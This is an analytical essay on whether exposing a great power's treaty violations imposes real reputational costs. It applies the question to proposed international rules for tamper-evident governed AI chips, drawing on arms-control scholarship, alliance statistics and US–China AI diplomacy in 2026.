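# Reputational costs to great powers from exposed treaty violations

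## Treaty violations, reputation and governed AI chips

Some states break agreements that limit what they may build, test, deploy or sell. When evidence of a breach becomes public, other governments may trust the offender's promises less. They may turn down its next proposal, or accept it only with more inspections and firmer guarantees. Scholars of international relations call this a reputational cost, and they disagree about how large it is. The disagreement matters most for great powers, because few states can punish a great power directly without hurting themselves.

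Researchers have proposed international rules for advanced AI chips, which governments would check through features on the chips, inspections, or both. If inspectors published proof that a great power had opened its chips and altered them to escape such rules, that country might lose allies and the ability to make later deals, or it might only get a few months of bad press. In the first case, inspectors who can only detect tampering could still prevent a good deal of it. In the second, the agreement would need some other penalty. No such agreement exists yet, so the evidence has to come from older agreements, mostly about weapons.

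### Terms

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Governments also sign texts that they regard as politically but not legally binding. A government can lose trust by breaking either kind, so the distinction matters less here than it does in law.

A party violates an agreement by doing what it forbids or failing to do what it requires. Leaving under the agreement's exit clause is not a violation, even if other parties object.

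Exposure is the publication of evidence that a state has broken an agreement. A rival's intelligence service can know of a violation for years without exposing it, perhaps because publication would reveal how it found out. Exposure does not always include attribution, which means showing that a particular state was responsible rather than an accident or a private actor. For example, photographs of an opened chip prove that someone opened it, but not who gave the order.

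A great power is a state with enough military and economic weight that other states cannot easily coerce it or do without it. Every list of great powers includes the United States and China, and most include Russia.

A state's reputation for compliance is other states' expectation, based on its past conduct, of whether it will keep its agreements. A state can have several reputations at once, because they exist only in the minds of others. Kelley (2017), in *Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation*, a study of how public grades influence governments, treats a reputation as an audience's estimate of the gap between what a state does and what the audience thinks it ought to do. Foreign governments and a state's own citizens may disagree about what it ought to do. Citizens who see chip rules as a foreign scheme to hold their country back might think better of their government for breaking them.

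### Reputational cost, retaliation and linkage

Suppose a builder takes a homeowner's deposit and does half the work. The homeowner withholds the final payment. The homeowner's sister, who owns the local hardware store, cuts off the builder's credit until the job is finished. A neighbor who was about to hire the same builder hears the story and insists on paying in stages.

The homeowner is retaliating. Retaliation is direct punishment, or matching non-compliance, by the party that the violation harmed. The sister is applying a linkage penalty, which is pressure in an unrelated area to force a change of conduct. Only the neighbor is imposing a reputational cost, and the neighbor may not want to punish anybody, since a careful customer would ask for staged payments after hearing such a story.

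A rough way to tell them apart is to suppose everyone became certain that the builder would keep every promise from now on. The neighbor would go back to the ordinary terms, but the homeowner might still hold back the money, and the sister might still refuse credit until the work was done.

Recent dealings between the United States and China show the same distinctions, though no treaty violation set them off. In early 2025 the US government put tariffs on Chinese goods and cited the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl as one reason. This was linkage, because it used trade pressure to serve a drug-control aim. China retaliated against US tariffs with export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The controls also cut supplies to other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a government in one of those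 countries then paid more for metal from elsewhere because it no longer counted on Chinese supply, China would bear something close to a reputational cost, even if that government had no wish to punish it.

In real cases, reputational costs are rarely this easy to separate from other penalties. In 1999 a national commission in Kazakhstan declined to list human trafficking among its priorities. In 2001 the US State Department gave the country its lowest grade, Tier 3, in its annual report on trafficking, and Kelley describes a jump in contacts with the US embassy as senior officials began to worry about the rating. The US ambassador attributed this to reputation, since Kazakhstan wanted others to see it as a modern country. But a bad enough grade could also lose a country aid, and the jump in contacts alone does not show whether officials worried more about aid or reputation.

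Most of the evidence on great powers makes it similarly hard to separate reputational damage from retaliation. Sanctions, broken-off talks and colder relations tend to occur together after a serious violation, and counting them all as reputational damage overestimates that damage. A state can retaliate without having lost trust in the violator. Under the Vienna Convention, a material breach of a two-party treaty entitles the other party to suspend or end it, whether or not trust has been lost.

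A reputational cost can also be real but too small to change a state's behavior. Kelley, who thinks reputation matters more than many scholars allow, grants that concern for it may not stop China from repressing human rights, but argues that the repression still carries costs in China's dealings with other states. The questions about chip tampering are therefore whether exposure would impose any cost on a great power and whether that cost would exceed what the power stood to gain.

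### Keeping promises and standing firm

Much of the scholarship on reputation concerns resolve, the willingness to fight or run risks instead of backing down, rather than treaty compliance. Kelley suggests that this emphasis may have arisen because the study of reputation matured during the Cold War, alongside the study of deterrence. Scholars typically asked whether a state that gave way in one crisis would face more challenges in the next.

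A government that secretly builds a forbidden missile, and keeps it after being caught, damages its reputation for compliance but may strengthen its reputation for resolve. Some leaders would consider that worthwhile, and Kelley allows that a few may want to be known as unpredictable or ruthless. Evidence on whether states suffer for backing down in a crisis is therefore weak evidence on whether they suffer for cheating on an agreement. The two reputations overlap in alliances, where keeping the promise may require going to war.

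For chip agreements, the relevant definition of a state's reputation is the political scientist Robert Keohane's from 1984, which Kelley quotes: "the belief of others that it will keep its future commitments." Kelley finds this too narrow in general because it leaves out standing, legitimacy and moral character. That objection is fair for human rights, Kelley's main contrast. The narrow definition fits arms control better, because the parties mostly want to know whether the other side will do what it signed. But if exposure hurt a government mainly by embarrassing it before people whose approval it wanted, a test based only on later treaties would miss the damage.

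### What a governed AI chip would be

AI companies train and run their models on thousands of specialized processors in large data centers. A governed AI chip is one of these processors whose location or use is subject to agreed rules. Compliance is checked by features on the chip, by inspection or by both.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an ambitious design for governed AI chips. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second, simpler device, the guarantee processor. All data going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could then issue signed statements about what the chip had been doing. It might certify the chip's approximate location, or that a model's training had used less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing the actual amount. If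 the parties wanted, the guarantee processor could also block forbidden uses, under rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together. It could stop the chip if the owner failed to install required updates, which might be due every three months.

The attraction is that states could check on one another without opening their models and methods to foreign inspectors. An outside body could in principle do the checking and report only the result, but Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to find one that all the major powers trust.

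The design then depends on the enclosure. If sensors detect an attempt to open it, they trigger the erasure of the secret key the chip uses to sign its statements, so the chip can no longer prove that they are genuine. The parties could also choose to have the chip permanently disable itself by burning out many microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues say the enclosure must resist even highly motivated states. They are confident that some variant of the design is feasible, but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

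That is a demanding standard, because a great power trying to defeat the enclosure would have the chips in its own buildings for years, with its own engineers, and could ruin hundreds of them while it practiced. This has led to interest in a more modest goal, tamper evidence, which means designing a device to show lasting signs if someone opens or alters it, without necessarily stopping them. Nuclear inspectors have long used this approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency puts seals on containers and equipment so that returning inspectors can tell whether someone has broken or replaced them, though anyone with a pair of cutters could get through. For chips, inspectors would pick samples, examine them for traces of interference, and compare their findings with the owner's declarations.

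Tamper-evident seals add no penalty of their own. A government deciding whether to tamper can be expected to weigh the gain against the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that would follow. Better seals and more frequent visits raise the chance of getting caught, but if the loss is close to zero, raising that chance from 50 to 95 percent hardly affects the decision. Petrie and colleagues evidently have this in mind, because one of their reasons for wanting chips that enforce rules automatically is that punishment does not deter "powerful states that can resist it." An agreement that relied on tamper evidence would give up that automatic penalty and depend instead on whether other governments responded to the inspectors' report with retaliation, linkage penalties, or more caution about the offender's next promise.

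### US–China AI diplomacy in 2026

The United States and China, whose promises would matter most to a chip agreement, held talks on AI in 2026 but are far from reaching one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that President Trump and President Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May but did not settle on one. On September 8 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of copying American models by training on their output, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the charge groundless. Less than two weeks later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the September trade talks included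 the first AI session under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

During Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments committed to setting up a channel for AI incidents and holding another round of the dialogue. The official texts reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differed slightly on timing, with the White House promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026." *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that the summit ended without a binding AI agreement.

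Chips do not seem to have been on the agenda for the U.S.-China AI talks due in November. In early October a Chinese state-media commentary account, 玉渊谭天, listed three likely subjects in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how fast, and how to bring other countries into the discussion. It also wanted the two sides to settle what should happen when one of them fails to report an incident, which is a minor compliance question. By November 17 the governments had announced no date for the talks. They also had not made public who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

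It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place or what it produced. In a Caixin commentary published on November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still treated incident reporting as a good first step and proposed subjects for later talks. No public account of a separate November session appears to have followed by early December.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026). But Trump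 had also spoken against global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen meetings, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

Violations of the military pledge would be hard to catch. Udinmwen (2026) noted at the end of November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Without a definition of a major military action or any right to inspect, one side could accuse the other but have very little evidence to publish.

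The published results of the two summits include no binding agreement on chips. The existing rules are American export controls, which the US government sets and changes alone. Bessent said in November that the most advanced chip China could buy under license was still Nvidia's H200, which he called second-tier, and that Chinese orders for it had been few. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access further, including to chips in overseas data centers that Chinese customers rent, AsiaOne reported. Because the Chinese government has made no promises on chips, a company that smuggles them past these controls breaks US law but no Chinese commitment.

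## Why exposure should cost a state, and why the cost may be small

In January 1961, governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the debate was about how to catch cheaters. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this neglected the harder part of the problem. In *After Detection – What?* (1961), a *Foreign Affairs* article, he argued that detection deters nobody unless unpleasant consequences follow. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his central claim that inspections will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction."

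Iklé had sorted the possible reactions into four kinds a year earlier, in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might respond politically. It might take military steps to get back to where it would have been without the agreement, or military steps that went further.

He expected little from world opinion, partly because "memory is so short." Economic and political sanctions would have more effect on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and would be hard to keep up. The injured government would usually have other long-term policies that it did not want to endanger over a past violation.

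Restoring the military balance has a different weakness. Suppose one side tests in secret and the other, on finding out, resumes its own tests until it has caught up. The cheater is then no worse off than if there had been no treaty, and if nobody had found out it would have been ahead. Iklé called this "heads you lose, tails we're even." He therefore wanted the victims to conclude that the violator was hostile, arm against it, and give up on negotiated restraint. This would be a "double sacrifice," because they would have to pay for the weapons and accept the risks of a faster arms race. For this to deter cheating, a would-be cheater would have to believe in advance that they would do it.

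Forty years later, Roberts found that the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many of which had their own bodies to handle suspected violations. But violators had rarely been brought back into compliance unless their regimes changed. Roberts also pointed out that a violation usually endangers only some of an agreement's members. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, did little about North Korea's violations, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

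### The case for a large cost

Sanctions and arms races are expensive for the states that resort to them. Reputational costs are less of a burden to impose, because a partner that becomes more careful is only protecting its own interests. Keohane included this idea in a general account of cooperation in *After Hegemony* (1984). In passages quoted in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones 2002), he argued that international rules depend partly on retaliation and partly on governments' wish to keep a good name. Even a selfish government may follow a rule it would rather break today, because it wants other states to make agreements with it later.

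The legal scholar Andrew Guzman uses reputation to explain why states obey international law. In his theory, as Blandford (2011) summarizes it in *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, punishing a violator burdens the state that does it, so each state would prefer to leave the punishment to others. States therefore in effect put up their reputations as collateral. A state with a good reputation gets more out of negotiations because other governments will concede more in return for a promise they believe. It loses some of that advantage when it breaks a promise.

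Guzman's *Reputation and International Law* (2006) sets out a simple model of how much reputation a state loses by breaking a treaty. Observers estimate what the state would give up by complying. They expect it to comply if that sacrifice is below some limit, which is higher for states with good reputations. Reputation changes when a state does something observers did not expect, so Iceland would gain none by keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho, and a government in the middle of a civil war would lose little by breaking an environmental treaty in regions too dangerous for its inspectors.

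If the gain from cheating on an agreement about weapons or advanced AI is larger than X, observers expect even reliable states to cheat, so a violation gives them no reason to change their view of the violator. A great power that altered its chips because it feared a decisive military disadvantage might be in roughly that position. A government also has less reputation to lose with rivals that already distrust it, though exposure might still surprise other countries. In a 2002 article that Blandford quotes, Guzman himself concluded that international law was unlikely to have much effect on arms agreements or the conduct of war.

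According to Brewster's *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009), Guzman's later book, *How International Law Works* (2008), compares reputational damage to ripples on a lake. The damage is greatest in the field where the violation happened and weakens with distance from it. A state that broke an arms agreement would lose the most trust in arms control, less in neighboring fields, and perhaps a little in trade. The reasoning is that a government willing to break one promise for an immediate gain probably cares less about the future than others had assumed. Its other promises would then be a bit less reliable too, and small losses of trust in many fields could add up.

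Guzman also lists four things that determine how much a violation damages a state's reputation: how serious it was, why the state did it, how many other states know, and how clear both the obligation and the breach were. Inspectors can affect the last two.

### A condition for compliance

These arguments fit into a simple condition. A state complies if

G < q(R + P)

where G is what it gains by cheating, q is the chance that others will expose the violation and be believed, R is the reputational cost, and P is the cost of retaliation. A successful denial lowers q even when inspectors have found the truth. The condition assumes that the violator keeps G whether or not anyone exposes it, and that a violation nobody exposes costs nothing.

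Iklé's complaint about restoring the balance follows from this. If the victims only cancel the cheater's gain, the penalty P equals the gain G. With no reputational cost, the condition becomes G < qG, which can never be true because q, the probability of exposure, is at most 1, and even when exposure is certain the cheater breaks even.

Inspections can also reduce G, the value of evasion. For instance, a cheater who has to hide from inspectors may have to work slowly or on a small scale. The framework in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) covers the effect of inspections on both G and the chance of detection.

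Some invented numbers show how much depends on time. Suppose a great power can gain 100 by opening its AI chips and removing the agreed limits, and nobody would retaliate, so P = 0. After exposure it would lose 20 a year, starting the following year, because other states would refuse agreements with it or demand harder terms. Its government gives later losses less weight, counting a loss next year at 0.9 of its full value, a loss the year after at 0.81, and so on. Economists call 0.9 the discount factor.

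If the losses never end and the government counts all of them,

R = 20 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 20 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 180.

This is more than 100, so a government that was certain of exposure would comply. If it counts only the next four years, R is 20 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656), or about 62, and it cheats even though exposure is certain. It would have to look eight years ahead for the losses to outweigh the gain.

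But exposure is rarely certain. If the probability of exposure, q, is 0.5, the expected loss is only 0.5 × 180 = 90 even with an endless horizon, so the state cheats.

| Years of losses the government counts | R | Chance of exposure needed if P = 0 | Retaliation needed if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless | 180 | above 56% | above 20 |
| Ten | 117 | above 85% | above 83 |
| Four | 62 | no chance is high enough | above 138 |

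Better seals and more frequent inspections could therefore change the decision of a patient government. Raising the chance of exposure from 50 to 95 percent would increase its expected loss from 90 to 171. The government that looks four years ahead would still cheat, because its expected loss would rise only from 31 to 59.

Losses would also last four years if the violator's government were very patient but other states forgot or forgave the violation after that time. R would again be about 62. The short memories Iklé remarked on can therefore matter as much as the violator's own impatience.

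### More than one reputation

The loss of 20 a year rests on the assumption that one violation makes a state a less attractive partner in a fairly wide range of agreements. Downs and Jones doubt this. They observe that a state often has a good record with one agreement and a poor record with another, and that other governments would be irrational to ignore the difference. In their example, the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but had paid its bills at NATO, the Western military alliance. Officials at each organization planned around the US record there and had little use for an average of the two.

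Their explanation starts from the fact that the cost of keeping an agreement goes up and down. A recession can make it politically painful to keep tariffs low but affect compliance with a pesticide agreement quite differently. The more a state benefits from an agreement, the larger the increase in cost the agreement can survive.

When a state breaks an agreement, others have reason to lower their estimates of how likely it is to comply only with agreements that it values no more than the broken one and that the same kinds of pressure could upset. Suppose a state abandons an agreement worth 50 to it because the burden of compliance has jumped to 60. The same jump would end an agreement worth 30, so the parties to that one should worry, but the parties to an agreement worth 200 have no particular reason to.

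Downs and Jones use this to argue against the idea that a great power must honor every small commitment to protect its large ones. When Haitian security forces turned away American troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a UN mission, a US policymaker lamented the blow to American credibility. But the United States didn't need to reassure Germany that it would still defend it, because no German official would have thought that Washington valued the two commitments equally.

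In alliances and trade agreements, where members can shut one another out, a great power that lets down a small state tends to lose little with large states, because they assume that they matter more to it. But other small states have reason to worry that it will let them down too.

The damage to a state's reputation from violating a chip agreement would depend largely on how much it valued the agreement and why it cheated. If fear of falling behind in AI led a great power to break an agreement it plainly considered vital, states that had less important agreements with it on military technology would have reason to doubt those too. The same fear would probably not lead it to break a fisheries treaty. Others would also infer less from the breach if the government had signed reluctantly and gained little from the agreement.

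In the worked example, suppose 12 of the 20 lost each year comes from security and technology agreements and the other 8 from everything else. If Downs and Jones are right that the damage stays within related fields, the government loses only the 12, and R over an endless horizon falls from 180 to 108. Even a patient government would then cheat unless the chance of exposure was above about 93 percent.

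A violation in one field sometimes seems to damage a state's relations in several others. Downs and Jones think these are generally linkage penalties, and they suggest checking where other governments pull back. A government worried about the violator's reliability will pull back where another broken promise would hurt itself most, while one trying to coerce the violator will pull back where doing so hurts the violator most. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of its human rights record, but did not threaten at the same time to keep it out of arms or environmental agreements. That looks much more like an attempt to coerce China than worry about its reliability.

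They also argue that if states comply because they fear retaliation from the state they would harm, telling everyone else about violations would do little to improve compliance. Researchers who find states cooperating often credit reputation instead, and so recommend more transparency to make violations more widely known.

Guzman accepts that states may well have several reputations but does not think this makes reputation unimportant. A state with a good record on trade still has that record to protect. He concedes that in an area where its record is already poor, a state may have little reason to worry about another violation. He thinks reputation, like anything else a government considers, can change a decision when the other considerations are closely balanced, but not when stronger interests outweigh it.

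Brewster questions whether reputational damage always spreads to other agreements as Guzman describes. A newly elected Green government might break a trade agreement that limited environmental regulation, and other states could reasonably expect it to comply with environmental treaties more faithfully than its predecessor did. In that case the violation reveals the government's preferences but is weak evidence of whether it respects law in general. The records of states that broke or left agreements show, at least in part, how far the damage spreads.

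### Short-lived governments and partners nobody can exclude

A state may last for centuries, but the people who decide whether to cheat will leave office much sooner. Brewster argues that theories of reputation wrongly treat the state as a single, very long-lived person. A government with two years left will mostly count the losses that arrive in those two years. Parties outlast individual leaders, but they also have to win the next election. Even a leader who served for a long time may not have expected to. Gerhard Schröder was chancellor of Germany from 1998 to 2005, but most commentators thought he was unlikely to be reelected in 2002.

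Dictators also differ in how far ahead they look. One with solid support at home may expect to rule indefinitely and so care about the country's reputation, while one who faces a revolt may not be planning beyond the next month. A secure one-party government might therefore belong near the top row of the table, and an American president near the bottom. If so, a purely reputational penalty would deter the one-party government more, other things being equal, although its violations might also be harder to expose.

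A change of government can also shorten the losses, because foreign observers may not hold a new government responsible for what the last one did. Brewster discusses the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged the United States' reputation for complying with the Geneva Conventions, the treaties on the treatment of prisoners and civilians in war. Observers who blamed the administration's views could regain trust once voters had replaced it. If they blamed the voters, they would first want to see a series of more moderate governments. If they blamed the president's wide wartime powers, they might wait for a constitutional change or a long record of restraint. In this last case, no single government could do much to improve the country's reputation, so it would have little reason to try.

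Blandford replies that foreign governments know too little about one another's politics to make such fine distinctions. He thinks they will rarely revise their opinion of a state just because its government has changed, and will wait for strong new evidence that it complies. He also notes that in the states Western governments found most threatening in 2011, including China and Russia, the real decision-makers had changed little for a long time.

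Brewster's objection about exclusion seems harder to answer for great powers. Some agreements only work if nearly every important state takes part. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions. If the other members had shut a country that missed its target out of later climate agreements, or made it harder to rejoin, they would probably have harmed the climate more than the violation did. Brewster says the same of threats to exclude states from the NPT. An agreement on AI chips without the United States or China would leave much of the world's AI computing outside the rules, so a threat to exclude either would not be very believable.

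Downs and Jones find few if any cases in which a state has punished a violator by ending an agreement and then refusing to make a similar one. They illustrate one possible reason with an imaginary group of oil producers that has agreed to limit output. One member breaks the limit, and the others punish it by returning to unrestricted production. Later, the offender points out that it has already lost more than it gained by cheating, and that everyone would be better off with a new agreement. Because all the members can foresee this, none of them believes a threat of permanent punishment. Governments may also prefer mild penalties because they expect to want leeway themselves one day.

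Other states can still let the violator back in on harder terms, such as more frequent inspections. This would probably be the most realistic reputational cost for a great power. But the great power would help negotiate those terms, and the others would still need its signature.

Brewster warns that if an analyst can choose the size of R after seeing what a state did, R will explain any decision. For example, the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in 2002 in violation of World Trade Organization rules. Under Guzman's theory, someone could argue that this made all American promises look weaker, or only those about politically sensitive industries like steel. Any useful estimate of R therefore has to come from what other governments did after a violation, such as the deals they refused or the extra conditions they asked for.

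### Doubts about whether past conduct matters

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that governments use a state's past conduct to predict its future behavior. The political scientist Jonathan Mercer questioned this in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), drawing mainly on research in social psychology. An action affects someone's reputation only if observers attribute it to character rather than circumstances. Mercer argues that people tend to attribute behavior they dislike to character and behavior they welcome to circumstances. If an adversary backs down in a crisis, the other side welcomes this and concludes that its own firm policy left the adversary no choice, so the adversary does not acquire a reputation for weakness.

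Daryl Press went further in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). From crises in the 1930s and the Cold War, he argued that leaders judge whether a threat is believable by the other side's current power and interests. Its record of carrying out threats seemed to matter very little to them.

Both books are about resolve rather than compliance, and Mercer's psychological theory may imply that breaking agreements does damage a state's reputation. Blandford observes that states dislike it when others break security agreements, so by Mercer's reasoning they should attribute the violation to the violator's character, perhaps even if the violator had an excuse. Downs and Jones take a position in between. They agree with Mercer that states judge one another by the particular situation or relationship, but see this as support for the idea that a state has multiple reputations.

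Press's argument carries over more easily. A government negotiating an arms agreement can ask what the other side would gain by cheating and whether inspectors would notice. Even a government that always negotiates this way and trusts nobody can learn about the present from news of an old violation. The violation shows that the other state wanted the forbidden thing badly enough to cheat, and perhaps that it knew a way around the inspections. So a government that cared only about power and interests could still reasonably demand better inspections the next time.

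### Violations as signs of threat

The condition may also leave out a harm to the violator. Blandford thinks legal scholars have underestimated the harm a state suffers from breaking security agreements because they count only lost treaty opportunities. In his view, other states see such a violation as a sign that the violator may be dangerous. He says that other states then form alliances against it, its rivals arm themselves, and governments stop cooperating with it in informal ways, such as voting with it at the UN or letting its military aircraft use their airspace.

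The written rule matters because it gives other governments a common line to watch. Blandford borrows from game theory the idea of a focal point, an answer that people can converge on without consulting each other because it stands out. Governments are always unsure of one another's intentions, and each might interpret a military buildup differently. If the buildup also crosses a line that the state publicly promised not to cross, they are more likely to become alarmed at the same time and respond together. This is close to the reaction Iklé wanted in 1961, though he doubted that governments would accept the burdens involved.

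Blandford counts all three results as reputational. The loss of informal cooperation is fairly close to a reputational cost in the narrow sense. But a country that joins a hostile alliance or buys more missiles is mainly protecting itself against attack, and it might do so even if it expected the violator to keep every other promise. The violator's losses from such responses would need a separate term alongside R and P.

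It is also hard to tell how much of the reaction is due to the violation itself. Blandford acknowledges that a buildup is alarming to some degree whether or not it is legal. In one of his examples, Soviet violations of the Allies' wartime agreements helped cement the Western alliance system at the start of the Cold War. But Western governments had many other reasons to fear the Soviet Union by then, including the size of its army.

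Chip tampering would raise the same difficulty, since other governments would learn about the broken promise and the extra computing power at the same time. Those that already felt threatened by the violator might move closer to its rivals. Countries far from the rivalry might do very little, as Middle Eastern governments did about North Korea. In the worked example, with an even chance of exposure, the most patient government would comply only if these reactions added more than 20 to its losses. For the government that looks only four years ahead, they would have to add about 138, which is more than it stood to gain by cheating.

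## What happened to states that broke or left agreements

Most of the statistical evidence on broken promises between states comes from military alliances, because researchers have unusually good records of them. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions project has catalogued the promises alliance members have made to one another since the early nineteenth century, and other scholars have judged who broke them.

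### New alliances after a violation

Gibler (2008), in *The Costs of Reneging*, studied alliances because research on crises had run into two problems. Threats in a crisis are often vague, and crises are not a random sample, since states rarely challenge a state whose threats they believe. An alliance treaty is a public promise made in advance, so other governments can compare it with what the state later did. Gibler tracked the records of leaders rather than countries, and found that leaders who had broken an alliance were less likely to form new ones. Their records also affected the disputes their countries got into.

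In *Previous commitments & future promises*, Kimball and Alatassi (2009) tested this much more crudely, by checking which of 60 states that had belonged to alliances that ended before 1950 later joined a new one. Of the 18 states that had broken an alliance, 17 did, compared with only 31 of the other 42. They concluded that a violation did not hinder later cooperation. The results do show that other states rarely excluded violators permanently. But Gibler's claim was about the odds of a new alliance while the same leader held office, and many of the leaders who broke alliances before 1950 would have left office by the time the new ones formed. States that sign many alliances also have more chances to break one, so the violators may just have been states that formed alliances more often.

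Crescenzi, Kathman and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, studied countries rather than leaders, from 1816 to 2000. They assumed that a government judges a possible ally partly by how that state treated others with foreign policies like the government's own. They found that a record of keeping alliances significantly improved a state's chances of joining new ones.

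LeVeck and Narang (2017) argue in *How International Reputation Matters* that other governments consider the circumstances of a violation. When many states are abandoning their allies at once, even fairly reliable governments do it, so observers learn little from one more case. Their unreliability score therefore gives a violation more weight if violations were rare in that region at the time. Malta and Mali each broke one alliance, but Malta, which broke its alliance in 1987, scores 81, while Mali, which did so in 1960, scores 6.

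The results depend on the weighting. LeVeck and Narang's online appendix covers 4,794 state-years (one observation per country per year). A simple count of past violations was only weakly related to whether a state gained a new alliance, and in the fuller models the relationship was indistinguishable from zero. The weighted score did predict fewer new alliances. The chance of a new alliance dropped right after a violation and recovered over about 15 years, longer than Iklé's remark about short memories would suggest. This result is somewhat fragile, because in a smaller sample of 2,217 state-years the weighted score had no detectable effect once LeVeck and Narang controlled for both outside threats and the time since the last violation.

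The same appendix allows a rough estimate for a great power. In the fullest of the main models, a major power's odds of gaining an alliance in a given year were about four times those of an otherwise similar state. The Soviet Union had broken five alliances by 1945, which gave it a score of 59. That score would cut its odds by around 45 percent, although the published coefficient is rounded and the true figure could be anywhere from about 25 to 60 percent. Even with a 60 percent cut, the Soviet Union would have had better odds than an otherwise similar minor power with a perfect record.

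Narang and LeVeck (2019), in *International reputation and alliance portfolios*, report that the Soviet Union had 12 separate two-party alliances in 1967 and again in 1970, the most any state held in one year between 1919 and 2001. Many of those allies were communist governments in Eastern Europe that had little choice, so this is poor evidence that anyone trusted Moscow. It does suggest that a great power can get allies without relying on trust.

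### Harder terms

A state with a bad record may still get its next alliance but have to accept more conditions. Mattes (2012) tested this in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, using two-party alliances formed between 1919 and 2001. If a prospective member had broken an alliance before, the partners might define more precisely when each had to help the other, tie the alliance to cooperation in other fields, or set up more joint military institutions. These provisions make a promise harder to evade, but they take resources to negotiate and maintain.

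Mattes expected to see these extra assurances mostly in alliances between states of similar power, and the results generally supported this. Equals depend on each other's help, so they have reason to insist on assurances. In an unequal alliance, the major power may not need them, and the minor power may want them badly but lack the leverage to get them. If chip agreements work the same way, a great power caught tampering could expect tougher demands from another great power, while a smaller country negotiating alone would probably have to accept the terms offered.

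Smaller countries can protect themselves by negotiating together. Narang and LeVeck compare alliances to investments, which a cautious investor spreads across many assets so that no single default is ruinous. They count 71 alliance violations between 1919 and 1989. For each violation in a state's past, its next alliance was about 4 percent more likely to have three or more members rather than two. In these larger alliances, the less reliable members tended to be militarily stronger. Narang and LeVeck interpret this as a trade-off in which states accept a less reliable ally in return for its strength, much as buyers of junk bonds accept a higher risk of default for a higher return. Great powers have the most strength to offer, even when their records are poor.

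Mistrust may not always lead to more elaborate commitments. In a survey in Leppo's dissertation on alliance design, South Koreans wanted less military integration with an unreliable ally, whereas Mattes would predict more joint institutions. Officials negotiating a treaty may see this differently from the public.

### Leaving a treaty

The broadest study of broken commitments, Schmidt's *Damaged Relations*, goes beyond alliances to cover 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010, on subjects from trade to human rights. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and left them unilaterally, with other members still bound, only 572 times. Because one departure tends to encourage others, which would distort comparisons, Schmidt analyzed only the 222 cases in which a state left first.

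Schmidt asked whether other states became less willing to enter agreements with a state after it left one. For each year, Schmidt counted the treaties another state joined that the departing state already belonged to. Canada's count toward the United States for 1975, for example, is four because Canada ratified four treaties that year that the United States had already ratified.

A fall in this count after an exit is weak evidence that the exit caused it, because states might have been joining fewer treaties anyway. Schmidt therefore compared members of the abandoned treaty with states that had never belonged to it. In a simplified example from the paper, members were joining an average of 1.5 of the departing state's treaties before the exit and 0.5 afterward, a fall of 1. Non-members went from 1 to 0.5, a fall of 0.5. Subtracting the non-members' fall from the members' leaves 0.5 as the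 effect of the exit. In the real analysis, Schmidt matched each member with non-members that had been similar in the four years before the exit, on measures including trade with the departing state, national power, level of democracy and the number of treaties they had been joining.

Over the seven years after an exit, members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the departing state than the matched non-members did. The gap was 5.3 percent after one year and peaked at 9.8 percent after four. The behavior of non-members did not change significantly. The version Schmidt published in the *American Journal of Political Science* gives the same average, and Schmidt's summary of that article again reports no significant effect on non-members.

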